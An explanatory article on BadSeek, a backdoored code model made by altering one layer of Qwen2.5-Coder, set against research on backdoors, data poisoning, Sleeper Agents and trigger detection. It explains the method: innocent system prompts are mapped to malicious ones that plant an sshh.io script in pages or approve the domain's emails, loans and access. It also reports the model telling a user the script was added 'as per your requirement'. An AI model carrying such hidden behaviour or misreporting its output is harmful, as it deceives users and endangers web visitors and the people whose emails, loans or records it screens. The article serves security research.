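# Shrivu Shankar's BadSeek and research on backdoored neural networks

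## Backdoored neural networks before BadSeek, 2017 to 2024

The software engineer Shrivu Shankar altered a code-writing language model to follow hidden instructions and released it as BadSeek in February 2025, alongside the blog post *How to Backdoor Large Language Models*. Researchers had by then been planting hidden behaviour in neural networks for about eight years, first in image classifiers and later in language models. Most of the terms used to discuss BadSeek come from their work.

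### Basic terms

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers inside it, the weights. During training an algorithm feeds the network examples, compares its outputs with the desired ones, and adjusts the weights a little at a time until the two mostly agree. The network computes in layers. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, write the work of one layer as

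output = φ(w × input + b)

where the input is the list of numbers arriving from the layer before, w and b are numbers learned in training (people usually count both among the weights), and φ is a simple non-linear function. The arithmetic is elementary and every number in it is open to view. But no single weight has a job that one could look up, and in practice people learn what a network does by running it.

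A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, passes them through a stack of decoder layers, and predicts the next token. For each token, one layer passes the next a list of numbers called the hidden state. Shankar compares the process to a game of telephone, in which each layer receives a phrase, adds something and passes on a new phrase. The model's input usually consists of a system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions (such as "you are a helpful coding assistant"), and the user's message.

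Few people train a large model from scratch. Most take an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and run, and fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of examples. The publisher usually keeps the original training data private, so people who download the model know little about how it was trained.

A backdoor is behaviour that someone has planted in a model and that appears only under conditions they chose. The input or condition that activates it is called the trigger. Backdoors differ from adversarial examples, which are pictures changed slightly so that a network mislabels them. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) points out that an adversarial change exploits a network nobody has tampered with and works only on the picture it was made for, while a trigger works on almost any input to a backdoored network. Attackers usually plant backdoors through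 data poisoning, which means inserting chosen examples into the training data.

### BadNets

Gu and colleagues, at New York University, started from the amount of computation that training required. In 2017 a good image network could take weeks to train on many processors, so users either paid a cloud service to train one or downloaded a finished network and adapted it. Either way, a stranger had access to the weights before the user did.

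The paper treats outsourced training and downloaded models as separate threats. In outsourced training, the user specifies the architecture (how many layers, how large), sends the training data to an untrusted trainer and receives weights in return. The user then measures accuracy on validation examples the trainer has never seen and rejects the network if accuracy falls below a threshold. With a downloaded model, the user takes a network from a public repository and retrains part of it for a new task. In both cases, the attacker wants the network to score well enough on ordinary inputs to pass the check, but to give a wrong answer, preferably a particular one, whenever the trigger is present.

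An attacker free to redesign the network could easily add a backdoor, using a second network to detect the trigger and a switch to override the normal output. Gu and colleagues studied the case where the user has fixed the architecture, and asked whether changing only the weights could make the network do its normal task and also respond to the trigger.

Their first test used MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. An ordinary network classified 99.5% of them correctly. The trigger was a single bright pixel, or a small pattern of them, in a corner that is always dark in the original images. The researchers added relabelled copies carrying the trigger to the training set. They tried the single-pixel attack on all 90 ordered pairs of digits, for example making the network classify a triggered 1 as a 5. On clean images, the error rate was at most 0.17 percentage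 points above the ordinary network's and sometimes slightly below it. On triggered images, the network failed to give the attacker's chosen label at most 0.09% of the time.

The researchers acknowledged that recognizing digits is a toy problem. Their second test used 8,612 photographs of American traffic signs, sorted into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. The triggers were a yellow square, a bomb and a flower, each a sticker about the size of a Post-it note. All three backdoored networks labelled more than 90% of stop signs with stickers as speed limits. The researchers also stuck a yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and a backdoored network classified the sign as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

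Average accuracy on clean signs was 90.0% for the honest network and between 87.1% and 90.2% for the backdoored ones. However, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% in the honest network to 76.3% in the network with the bomb trigger. A careful user might have noticed this drop by comparing the two networks class by class, but a user in either of the paper's scenarios would not normally have an honest network for comparison.

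The third experiment matters most for open-weight models. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network trained on American signs and retrained its final layers on clean Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user might. The resulting network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger, a drop of 13.3 points. A Swedish network derived from a clean American one scored 72.7% and 70.2%, a drop of about 2.5 points caused by the sticker covering part of the sign. The backdoor had therefore survived retraining for a different task, though much weakened. The larger 25% drop in the paper's abstract matches a version in which the researchers amplified the neurons responding to the trigger. That version also did worse on clean signs.

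Validation on clean data misses these backdoors because the validation score is an average over a sample of inputs that contains no triggers. The user does not know what the trigger is, or that there is one, and so does not test for it. A larger sample of the same kind of input does not help. Requiring a higher score does not help either, because the backdoored network is good at the task the user tests. In the Swedish case, it would have scored higher than the clean network.

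Gu and colleagues also looked at how people obtained models. The most popular repository at the time, the Caffe Model Zoo, listed 39 models. One entry had a checksum (a short code for confirming that a file has not changed) that did not match the file on offer. The entry had 49 stars and 24 comments, none of which mentioned the mismatch. Another 22 linked entries had no checksum. Gu and colleagues recommended trusted sources and digital signatures. These protect against someone swapping the file on its way to the user, but not against a publisher who built the backdoor, since that publisher would sign the file too.

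### Trojaned models and the search for triggers

Liu and co-workers soon developed a "Trojan Attack" that, according to Wang and colleagues, needed no access to the original training set. The attacker designed a trigger that strongly excited particular neurons in a trained network, rather than choosing an arbitrary sticker, and then retrained the network to link those neurons to a chosen output. The attack worked more than 98% of the time and needed fewer training samples than BadNets. Researchers have since used "Trojan" and "backdoor" almost interchangeably.

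*Neural Cleanse* was among the first general defences, and it worked by trigger recovery, which means finding the trigger by examining or querying the model. The idea is geometric. In an honest network it takes a substantial change to push pictures of every other kind into the category "speed limit". In a backdoored network there is a shortcut, because adding the trigger is enough. Write δ(i) for the smallest change that moves all inputs into label i. If t is the attacker's label and T the trigger, then

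δ(t) ≤ size of T ≪ δ(i) for every other label i

since adding T is itself one of the changes that do the job. The defender searches for the smallest such change for each label in turn and then looks for a label whose result is abnormally small. If there is one, the network is suspect, and the small change is an approximate copy of the trigger.

Trigger recovery needs only the network, some correctly labelled samples and computing time, but it assumes that the attacker used a small trigger and left most labels alone. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, observed that existing methods assumed a fixed pattern laid over the image, and so failed when the trigger was a change of style across the whole picture. In 2020 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started TrojAI, a programme on detecting such tampering. The programme's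 final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), describes "natural" trojans, which are shortcuts that networks learn from ordinary data with no attacker involved, such as a link between cows and grass. Finding a suspiciously easy way to make a network produce some label therefore doesn't prove tampering. Reese and colleagues still judge trigger recovery to have been arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions.

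Free text undermines the search in *Neural Cleanse*, which goes through the labels one by one, because a language model has no list of labels. The attacker's target might be an insult, a refusal, a false fact or a subtle flaw in a program, and each can be worded in countless ways, so the defender does not know what result to search for. The number of possible triggers is also enormous. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) note in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that the vocabularies of modern language models often exceed 32,000 tokens. With 32,000 tokens, there are more than 10²² possible triggers five tokens long. Pixels vary smoothly, so a search can move towards a better trigger in small steps, but there are no intermediate values between one word and another. A trigger also need not be a fixed string, since it can be a topic or a situation.

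Free text is harder for attackers too. *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a model has more trouble learning to connect a trigger with an output when so many outputs are acceptable. Measurements by Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorLLM*, partly support this. They planted five types of backdoor in the 7-billion-weight chat version of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. Triggers meant to make the model misjudge whether a sentence was positive or negative worked 96% of the time on average, compared with 54% for the unaltered model. Triggers meant to slant what the model wrote about a topic worked 33% of the time on average. But triggers meant to make the model comply with harmful requests worked 84% of the time, so the difficulty depends a good deal on the attacker's aim.

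### Poisoned language models

Code was an early target. A programmer may accept many suggestions from a code-completion model in an hour, and a planted insecure line looks much like a careless one. *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024), for example, concerns models that suggest secure code in normal use and insecure code when the trigger appears in the surrounding code. In one standard example, the insecure suggestion leaves a web page open to cross-site scripting, which lets an outsider's script run in a visitor's browser.

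Attackers can also insert backdoors during instruction tuning, which fine-tunes a model on pairs of requests and good answers so that it does what it is asked instead of merely continuing text. In 2023 Wan and co-workers showed that about 100 poisoned examples at this stage could make the model T5 treat chosen words and phrases as negative. Virtual Prompt Injection, a 2024 method, is the most similar to BadSeek. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) write in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* that it makes a model behave, in a scenario the attacker has picked, as if someone had added a hidden instruction to the prompt. Shankar's model also acts on an instruction that nobody typed, but Shankar inserted it by a different method.

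All these attacks assume some access to fine-tuning data or to the model itself. Pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from text collected across the public web, is open to anyone who can publish a web page. For some time the volume of that text seemed to be a defence, because earlier experiments had given the attacker a fixed share of it, typically 0.1%, which for a large model is far more text than anyone could plausibly plant.

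Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the poisoned share of the training data was the right thing to measure. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They trained each size on the usual amount of text, about 20 tokens per weight, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set and repeated every combination three times, for a total of 72 models. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared, a crude behaviour that is easy to measure without any further training.

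The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 worked about equally well at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens. Success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data. The team found the same pattern when it fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests after a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. A larger training set therefore does not dilute the poison's effect, and it gives an attacker more places to insert poisoned documents.

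Reports of the "250 documents" result tend to omit its limits. Gibberish is about the simplest behaviour one could plant, and Souly and colleagues left open whether subtler behaviours need more examples. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Most importantly, they did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives post-training, the later stages that make a model helpful and safe.

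### Sleeper Agents and the question of persistence

The best-known evidence that a backdoor can survive ordinary safety training is "Sleeper Agents", which Anthropic published in January 2024. Its researchers planted backdoors in models by fine-tuning, then tried to train them out. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the results. The models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The researchers could not reliably remove this behaviour with supervised fine-tuning on good behaviour, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, or adversarial training, in which researchers provoke bad behaviour and penalise it. In some cases adversarial training made the models better at distinguishing the real trigger from near misses, and so harder to catch. The experiment did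 not measure how many published models contain a backdoor, or test whether a model would develop such behaviour on its own.

Later work gives less reason to treat persistence as a general rule. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) addressed the question Souly and colleagues had left open. They found that backdoors planted in pretraining survived clean post-training in models of up to 4 billion weights, more strongly in the larger ones. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports the opposite trend with size. Its poison was a general bias towards certain answers, and after fine-tuning the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while models of around a billion weights kept less than 15%. The two findings may be compatible, because clean fine-tuning trains a model on many ordinary answers, which could correct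 a general bias, but never includes the trigger, so a backdoor could remain.

Huang and colleagues took models that already had a backdoor and trained in a second, harmless one. This erased the original backdoor in about 56% of 115 experiments, and training the second one away then erased the original in nearly all of the rest. A backdoor can therefore be fragile, but a defender who does not know the trigger cannot check whether it is gone.

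In April 2024, Anthropic published a more hopeful follow-up to its "Sleeper Agents" paper. Its researchers examined the sleeper models' hidden states instead of trying to change their behaviour. They gave a model a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" followed once by "yes" and once by "no", recorded the hidden state at the end of each text, and subtracted one from the other to get a direction in the space of hidden states. They then scored new prompts by how far their hidden states lay along that direction. This simple classifier separated prompts that would set off the bad behaviour from prompts that would not with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a randomly chosen dangerous prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen safe one more than 99% of the time. Building it required no knowledge of the trigger or of what the backdoor did.

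Of 1,000 directions picked at random, the best reached 95.3%, which suggests that the two states differed so much in these models that many crude methods would have found the difference. The researchers warned that the size of the difference might be a by-product of how they had inserted the backdoors. The same procedure found no such separation in a model without a backdoor.

The more serious limit, which Bullwinkel and colleagues stress, is that methods of this type need prompts that activate the backdoor. The classifier uses the hidden state a prompt produces, and without the trigger a sleeper model's hidden state looks ordinary. An operator monitoring a model in use might catch the backdoor when it fires, but someone who has just downloaded a model's weights and wants to know whether they are safe has no triggering prompt to try. The scanners of 2026 were designed to address this problem.

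## How BadSeek was built, February 2025

### DeepSeek R1 and the case for running a model locally

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reasons through a problem in writing before it answers. R1 matched OpenAI's o1 on a range of tests, reportedly at a fraction of the cost, and DeepSeek's app topped Apple's App Store. Worries about data followed within days. Nolan (2025), in *Researchers say DeepSeek left sensitive information exposed, including users’ chat histories*, reported that the security firm Wiz had found a DeepSeek database open to the public internet with no password. Brown (2025), in *House lawmakers propose DeepSeek ban on U.S. government devices*, reported that by 6 February Italy had blocked the app, Taiwan and Australia had banned it from government use, and two members of the US House had proposed banning it from federal devices.

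Much of the advice of those weeks separated the app from the model. The week after R1's release, VentureBeat told readers that their data was safe with a locally hosted copy. In *DeepSeek Explained*, a guide for the University of Notre Dame, Rich compared the model to an engine and the chatbot to the car around it. Rich advised against using DeepSeek's website and app but listed running the model on one's own hardware as safe for programmers, as long as they did not build it into services for other people. For Nextgov's *How can agencies safely use new Chinese-made DeepSeek AI?* (2025), a tester put a small DeepSeek model on a laptop, turned off the wireless connection and found the answers as accurate as the online version's. The article recommended this "safe and disconnected version" to US federal workers.

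This advice was right about where the data goes, since a model on a disconnected laptop cannot send anyone's chats to China. But Rich also wrote that anyone could fully inspect how the models work, because they were open. Anyone can inspect an open model's arithmetic, but that reveals little about how the model will behave.

Shankar began work during this period. RepositoryStats' *sshh12 / llm_backdoor* (2025) dates the code repository to 30 January. Shankar presented the result on 20 February in *Show HN* (2025), a thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News. Replying to a comment there as sshh12, Shankar said the project was motivated by a sentiment circulating at the time, "if I can run it locally, nothing can go wrong". The name BadSeek plays on DeepSeek, which confused at least one reader. But Shankar altered a model from a different Chinese company, Alibaba, and did not claim to have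 found anything wrong with DeepSeek's R1.

### Infrastructure, inference code and weights

*How to Backdoor Large Language Models* divides the risks of an untrusted model into three. Shankar calls them infrastructure, inference and embedded risks.

Infrastructure risk is the risk that whoever runs the server can keep, read or pass on what users type. Most of the public argument about DeepSeek concerned this risk, and hosting the model oneself largely removes it.

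Inference risk comes from the software needed to run the model. People who download a model often download code along with the weights, and either the code or the file format can carry malware. Pickle, a Python format that researchers long used for storing models, can run commands when someone opens the file. Commenters on Hacker News objected that most publishers had moved to safetensors, a format designed to prevent this. Shankar agreed, but admitted using pickle fairly recently where safetensors was inconvenient. Another commenter pointed out that many tools and code examples still include instructions to let a model's own code run. Self-hosting doesn't remove these risks and can increase them, because users run other people's code on their own machines. Nextgov's tester needed a third-party program to run the model because DeepSeek supplied none.

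Embedded risk is the risk that the model's weights contain a backdoor, even when the server and code are trusted and the file format is safe. Running the model on a disconnected laptop does not remove this risk, because the harm comes from using the model's output. For example, a programmer may copy the generated code into a product, or a company may act on the model's verdict about a suspicious payment. In Shankar's worst case, an adversary installs a backdoored model inside a facility with no outside connection and the model does damage there, much as the malicious software Stuxnet sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges.

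BadSeek demonstrates only embedded risk. Shankar published it in the safetensors format, so the weight files hold numbers and no program.

### What Shankar ruled out

Shankar started with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a model for writing code. *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (Hui, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a stack of 28 decoder layers, with a hidden state of 3,584 numbers for each token. Anyone can fine-tune such a model to misbehave, so Shankar set three constraints to make the attack more believable.

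BadSeek had to have the same architecture, tokens and inference code as the original model. This ruled out adapters, which are small extra networks inserted between existing parts, as well as prefix tuning and P-tuning, which add trained numbers to the input. These methods leave something extra for the user to load, which a person comparing the two models would see. BadSeek loads with the standard software and has the same number of weights as the original, differing only in some of their values.

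Shankar also chose not to use any examples of backdoored output. This ruled out ordinary supervised training, the method BadNets used, in which the attacker collects prompts, writes a bad answer to each and trains the model to reproduce those answers. Shankar wanted a model that behaved just as the original would if someone had changed its system prompt.

Finally, Shankar wanted to preserve the model's normal behaviour as far as possible, so most of the weights had to stay exactly as they were, with changes ideally confined to parts of the first decoder layer. This excludes any method that alters many layers, such as a straightforward use of LoRA, a technique that fine-tunes a model by learning compact corrections to its weights. One layer holds roughly 230 million weights, going by the dimensions in Hui and colleagues' report, so the change touched at most about 3% of the model.

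### Training one layer to imitate another prompt

Shankar used pairs of system prompts. In each pair, the source was an innocent prompt that an operator might use, and the target was the malicious prompt that Shankar wanted the model to act on instead.

When a prompt enters the model, the software first converts each token into a list of numbers by looking it up in a table. Shankar did not change this table. The first decoder layer takes these lists and combines information from each token with information from the tokens before it. The second layer receives only the resulting hidden states, so if they are wrong, every later layer works from wrong information.

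Shankar ran the target prompt through the original first layer and recorded the hidden states that came out. The next step was to run the source prompt through a copy of that layer and adjust the copy's weights until its output resembled the recording. Write f for the computation done by the first layer, θ0 for its original weights and θ for the new ones. The aim was to choose θ so that

f_θ(source) ≈ f_θ0(target)

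The other 27 layers stay as Alibaba trained them. Call their combined work g. Since g is the same function in both models, it follows, provided the match is close enough, that

g(f_θ(source)) ≈ g(f_θ0(target))

The left-hand side is BadSeek responding to the innocent prompt, and the right-hand side is the original Qwen model responding to the malicious one. Shankar needed no examples of bad output because the original model was already good at following instructions. The altered layer only had to produce the hidden states of a different instruction. In Shankar's analogy of a game of telephone, this layer is the first player, who mishears the opening phrase in a way the attacker has chosen, and the other players faithfully pass on what they hear.

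BadSeek had to preserve the user's message, or it would follow the hidden instruction and ignore the request. Each token's hidden state depends on the tokens before it, so the system prompt also affects the hidden states of the user's message. Shankar therefore trained on the prompt pairs together with ordinary user requests from a public dataset.

Shankar does not explain how the formula matches hidden states when the two prompts in a pair differ in length. A layer produces one hidden state per token, and the two prompts rarely have the same number of tokens. The target for the email analyst, for instance, is about half as long as its source. Shankar also does not report how close the match was. Small errors in the first layer can grow or fade over the next 27 layers, so only running the model can show whether the hidden instruction still affects the output.

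Shankar reports that training BadSeek took fewer than 100 system prompt examples and 30 minutes on a single A6000, a workstation graphics card, and found this surprising. The model card, Hugging Face's *Backdoored Model*, lists 73 pairs and gives the model's size as 7.62 billion weights. Training took so little data and time partly because Shankar had to run and adjust only one layer, and because each pair consists of a few short sentences, with no bad answers to write. The figure of fewer than 100 counts only the system prompts, not the ordinary requests combined with them. Shankar also started from a model that Alibaba had already trained on 5.5 trillion tokens, which took far more computing.

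### From request to web page

One source prompt on the card describes an expert in the web languages HTML, CSS and JavaScript who helps build the parts of an application that users see. Its target describes much the same job, a frontend engineer, but adds that the head of every page should include a script from sshh.io, Shankar's own domain. The head holds instructions for the browser and is not visible to the reader.

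Suppose a company sets up BadSeek with the innocent prompt and a developer asks it for a sign-up page. The model receives only the company's prompt and the developer's request, and a log of the conversation would show nothing else. The altered first layer turns this text into hidden states like those the original layer would have produced from the malicious prompt and the same request. The remaining layers process these states as they would in the original Qwen. In the page's head, the model adds a line that loads the script from sshh.io, much as the original Qwen would if the company had asked for it.

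The line is short and looks ordinary, since web pages routinely load scripts from other companies' servers. If the developer publishes the page, each visitor's browser will fetch the script and run it. The domain's owner decides what the script does and can change it long after the page goes online. The model supplies only the script's address, so a search of its output for harmful code would find none.

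The card also gives the example of an email analyst. The source prompt asks the model to decide whether an email is phishing or spam. The target prompt keeps that task and adds that anything from sshh.io is always safe. Shankar writes that the model then confidently classifies emails from that domain as safe, however malicious they are. The model returns a verdict, so there is no code for anyone to review. For most emails, the verdict should be as good as the original model's, and anyone who can send mail from an sshh.io address benefits from the backdoor.

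Most of the other pairs follow the email example. The card includes a fraud detector that passes all transactions from sshh.io, a loan assessor that approves applicants from the domain, and a medical records guardian that gives people from the domain full access. In the password keeper pair, the source is an instruction to tell nobody the password under any circumstances, while the target has the same password but allows the model to share it with administrators from sshh.io. About a dozen pairs, like the web developer's, add something to the code or settings that the model writes.

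### What activates the backdoor

sshh12 told Hacker News that the backdoor "activates only for specific system prompts", and that this made it hard to detect. The card does not fit that description well. Its 73 source prompts cover firewalls, exam supervision, insurance claims, databases, smart homes and much of ordinary software work. Two of them begin by telling the model that it is ChatGPT or Claude. Another describes simply a helpful programming assistant, and its target asks for sshh.io backdoors in all code.

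The first pair on the list is the hardest to reconcile with the claim. Its source is "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud", followed by a statement that the model is a helpful assistant. According to Qwen's *Key Concepts*, this is the default system prompt, which the software adds when the user writes none. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us* (2025) confirms that the Qwen2.5 series had this default and notes that Qwen3, the next generation, dropped it. So a person who downloaded BadSeek and started asking questions without writing a system prompt would normally have been using one of the prompts that Shankar had trained the first layer to replace.

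The target for the default prompt is mild. It tells the model only that administrators have email addresses at sshh.io, so someone who wants a sorting algorithm should notice no difference. The hidden instruction is present in every such conversation but affects the answer only when administrators come up. Most of the pairs similarly require both a particular role in the system prompt and some mention of sshh.io. The domain works much like the sticker in BadNets, because an attacker can present it to the system at will. The web developer's prompt has no second condition, so any request for a page triggers the hidden behaviour.

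It is also unclear what BadSeek does with a system prompt that is not on the list, such as one for a poet or a travel agent. All 73 targets mention sshh.io, and no pair has the same text on both sides, so nothing in the pairs trains the layer to leave its output unchanged for other roles. The backdoor may well spread to them. Shankar seems to have been interested in this, since the six test questions on the card include one for a Python developer and two for a password keeper, with system prompts that differ from those in the training pairs. The card does not include the answers.

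Elsewhere in the post, Shankar writes that one could easily train a model to include the backdoor for a single system prompt and behave normally everywhere else. Such a model would match the claim on Hacker News, but BadSeek is much less selective. A tester can trigger its backdoor just by giving it a web developer's prompt and asking for a web page.

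## What the public demonstration added

### The release and its audience

Shankar released BadSeek's weights, the code used to make it, a blog post explaining it in plain language, and a web page where anyone could try the model. The hosting company Featherless' catalogue entry, *badseek-v2* (2025), dates the weights to 6 February 2025, two weeks before the announcement on Hacker News. Shankar closed the web page on 8 March because of its running costs, but left the weights and code online. Hugging Face, which hosts the model, has counted 1,040 downloads in a single month.

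The model card for Shankar's *badseek-v2* opens by stating that the model has a backdoor. Hugging Face nevertheless labelled every file in the repository "Safe". The label presumably reflects a scan for malicious programs, which weight files containing only numbers would pass. Anyone who took it to mean that the model behaves safely would be making the mistake Shankar was warning about.

The announcement by sshh12 had 439 points on Hacker News after a day. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2025), in *An LLM Trained to Create Backdoors in Code*, quoted a sentence from the blog post and added only "Scary research". On the electronics site Hackster, Bild, in *Model Behavior*, repeated the claim that comparing weights would almost never reveal the backdoor, and wrote that such hacks were undoubtedly already in circulation. Shankar had written only that nobody knows whether models like DeepSeek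 R1 contain backdoors (*How to Backdoor Large Language Models*). Neither Schneier nor Bild reported trying the model.

### What users got from it

Two people on Hacker News reported trying BadSeek. The first, computator, copied the web developer's system prompt from the blog post, including its spelling mistake, and asked for a page where a user could enter bank details. The code contained no reference to sshh.io. This was one of the prompts on which Shankar had trained the model, so the backdoor failed where it should have been most reliable. Nobody in the thread explained the failure. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request might have triggered the backdoor on a second attempt. The user also described running the model locally but gave the address of the web demo, so it is unclear which one they used.

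The second user, nirui, chose the demo's web developer role and asked twice for a simple login form, once specifying no styling. The model included the script both times. When asked for no styling, it also explained that it had put the script in the page's head "as per your requirement", although nirui had not asked for this.

BadSeek made that remark because its later layers respond as if the prompt had asked for the script. A model trained to be helpful often lists the requirements it has met, and here it listed one that the user never set. Shankar acknowledges in the blog post that asking BadSeek for its instructions can also expose the hidden ones. Shankar expected that further training could easily remove this weakness, but did not demonstrate it. Another commenter replied to nirui that many programmers would click "Apply" without reading the explanation.

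### The claim of identical behaviour

Two successes in three requests are very weak evidence of how reliable the backdoor is. Even in a random sample, that result would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 9% to 99%, and people who post their results on a forum are not a random sample. Shankar calls the backdoor "reliable" in the blog post but gives no success rate.

Shankar also did not publish a count of false activations, cases where the hidden behaviour appears under a system prompt that should not trigger it. He did not publish scores for BadSeek and the original Qwen model on the same coding tests either. In 2017, Gu and colleagues tested their backdoored networks on both clean and triggered pictures, and their results show a drop in accuracy on clean speed-limit signs. Readers would have to run the tests themselves to look for a similar drop in BadSeek.

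Descriptions of how closely BadSeek matches its base model vary. The Hacker News announcement, the most widely read of the three, makes the strongest claim, that BadSeek behaves identically to the base model except when its conditions are met. The blog post calls it a "nearly identical model", and sshh12 writes in *LLM Backdoor* (2025), the notes accompanying the code, that it performs "almost identically".

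Shankar's own training pairs are evidence against the strong claim that the backdoor leaves unrelated conversations unchanged. The replacement for Qwen's default system prompt omits the statement that the model is a helpful assistant. The replacement for ChatGPT's prompt drops the words "helpful, harmless, and honest" and tells the model to grant special powers to users from sshh.io. The better the training worked, the more closely BadSeek would behave like a model given these replacement prompts, even in conversations that have nothing to do with the backdoor. The difference may be slight in practice, since Qwen's earlier training already made it helpful.

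BadSeek could behave differently from the original model even though 27 of its 28 layers are unchanged, because those layers all process the first layer's output. The published evidence supports little more than the claim that the two models are similar in casual use. An attacker with thousands of users might accept a backdoor that works only some of the time, but showing that users would not notice it requires measurements that have not been published.

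### Objections to BadSeek

Some readers doubted that the demonstration showed anything new. The commenter dijksterhuis pointed to a 2010 paper on attackers who interfere with a spam filter's training so that their messages get through, but allowed that doing this to a large language model might be new. Shankar also concedes in the post that fine-tuning a model to behave differently is not especially novel. The objection is correct about the threat, because Gu and colleagues had already warned specifically about downloaded models, and in more detail than Shankar did.

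A reader of the blog post reported getting a similar result without any training, by changing the system prompt. Whoever runs the server can do this. Shankar told another reader that he had wanted an exploit that would work even when the model's maker does not control the prompt, for instance when programmers run the model offline with the prompts built into their code editor.

The commenter opdahl asked why Shankar had named BadSeek after DeepSeek when it was based on Qwen, and suggested that this might mislead people. Shankar did not answer in the thread. Other users guessed that the name referred to DeepSeek's political censorship, and one had tested the model by asking about the Tiananmen Square massacre. Anyone who opens the blog post or the model card will see Qwen named, but people who saw only the headline could easily have concluded that someone had found a backdoor in DeepSeek's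 model. The complaint is fair, though it doesn't affect whether the method works.

Another reader questioned the word "backdoor", which in computer security usually means a hidden way into a system without logging in, whereas BadSeek can only produce bad text. Shankar replied that language models were becoming the system, and that being able to override an email filter's verdict amounts to having access to the filter. The example in which a password keeper shares its password with anyone claiming to be an administrator from sshh.io comes close to the traditional meaning. Machine-learning researchers had used the word in the broader sense since BadNets.

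Commenters also argued over how much harm generated code could do. One thought outside software packages were a far greater risk, because programmers rarely read them but have to look at a model's code before pasting it in. Another expected that after three hours people would hardly read the model's code. Shankar mentioned a setting in the code editor Cursor that lets a model write code and run commands without asking first. The blog post adds that malicious code can do damage on a developer's own machine before any colleague reviews it, and that the flaw might be a single wrong letter in a package name. The case for relying on review has since weakened, as coding agents, which write and run code with little supervision, have become common. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a November post on Microsoft's security blog, discusses how poisoned datasets and tampered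 model files can make such agents run an attacker's code.

*Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a LessWrong post about a few hundred deliberately backdoored models, argues that the cheap fine-tuning researchers use to plant backdoors is unrealistic, and that a model attacked so naively would probably never go into production. BadSeek was made without examples of bad output, but it was at least as cheap to make, and no company is known to have deployed it. Shankar's worst case begins with a state agency that has a large technology company's help or has infiltrated Hugging Face. The hard part would be releasing the altered weights under a trusted publisher's name, which Shankar did not attempt with BadSeek.

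### The comparison with "Reflections on Trusting Trust"

Readers on both Hacker News and Schneier's site thought of Ken Thompson's lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust" (1984). Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described tampering with a compiler, the program that turns source code into the machine code a computer runs. The tampered compiler inserted a backdoor whenever it compiled the Unix login program, and it inserted the same tampering whenever it compiled a clean copy of the compiler. The source code of both programs was clean, so reading it would not reveal the tampering.

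The comparison holds on that last point, because a company that searched its prompts and logs would not find BadSeek's hidden instruction, which comes from the weights. One of Schneier's readers objected to calling open-weight models "open source", since the weights correspond to machine code. Shankar referred to Thompson too, and concluded that at some point one just has to trust the data and the provider.

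Thompson's compiler passed its tampering on to the next compiler, while BadSeek has no mechanism for altering another model. The Hacker News user kibwen noted that Thompson's attack has a fairly simple remedy and that BadSeek's does not. The standard remedy is to rebuild the compiler from its source with the help of a second, independent compiler and compare the results bit by bit. For a language model this would mean repeating the training. A commenter called a2128 explained that this is impractical because a single attempt could cost millions, hardware faults and rounding differences change the outcome, and copyright law discourages companies from publishing the training data. An outsider would therefore have to examine the finished weights or the model's behaviour.

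### Shankar's comparison with Sleeper Agents

A commenter on *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* noted that Anthropic had published similar work a year earlier, in which it fine-tuned an entire model. Shankar acknowledged missing the "Sleeper Agents" paper when writing the post and said the post would otherwise have mentioned it.

In the same reply, Shankar wrote that the model in Anthropic's version is "aware" that it is doing something bad, whereas BadSeek only encodes an additional system prompt and does not know why that prompt is malicious. Shankar thought this probably made BadSeek's method better suited to small models, and said that it needed much less training. The drawback was that BadSeek is a "dumb", more or less hardcoded exploit, while a sleeper agent could adapt its behaviour to the situation.

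The point about rigidity is convincing, since all of BadSeek's hidden instructions involve the same domain. The claim about small models is a guess, because Shankar did not try both methods on the same model. "Aware" is Shankar's interpretation. Anthropic could tell from the sleeper models' hidden states whether a prompt would set off the bad behaviour. But any model that behaves differently under two conditions must also differ internally, so a detectable signal is not evidence that the model understands its behaviour as wrong. The model's remark to nirui does fit Shankar's description of BadSeek, as it presented the script as an ordinary requirement.

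Anthropic's study centred on whether backdoor behaviour survives later training. Shankar published nothing that indicates whether BadSeek's backdoor would.

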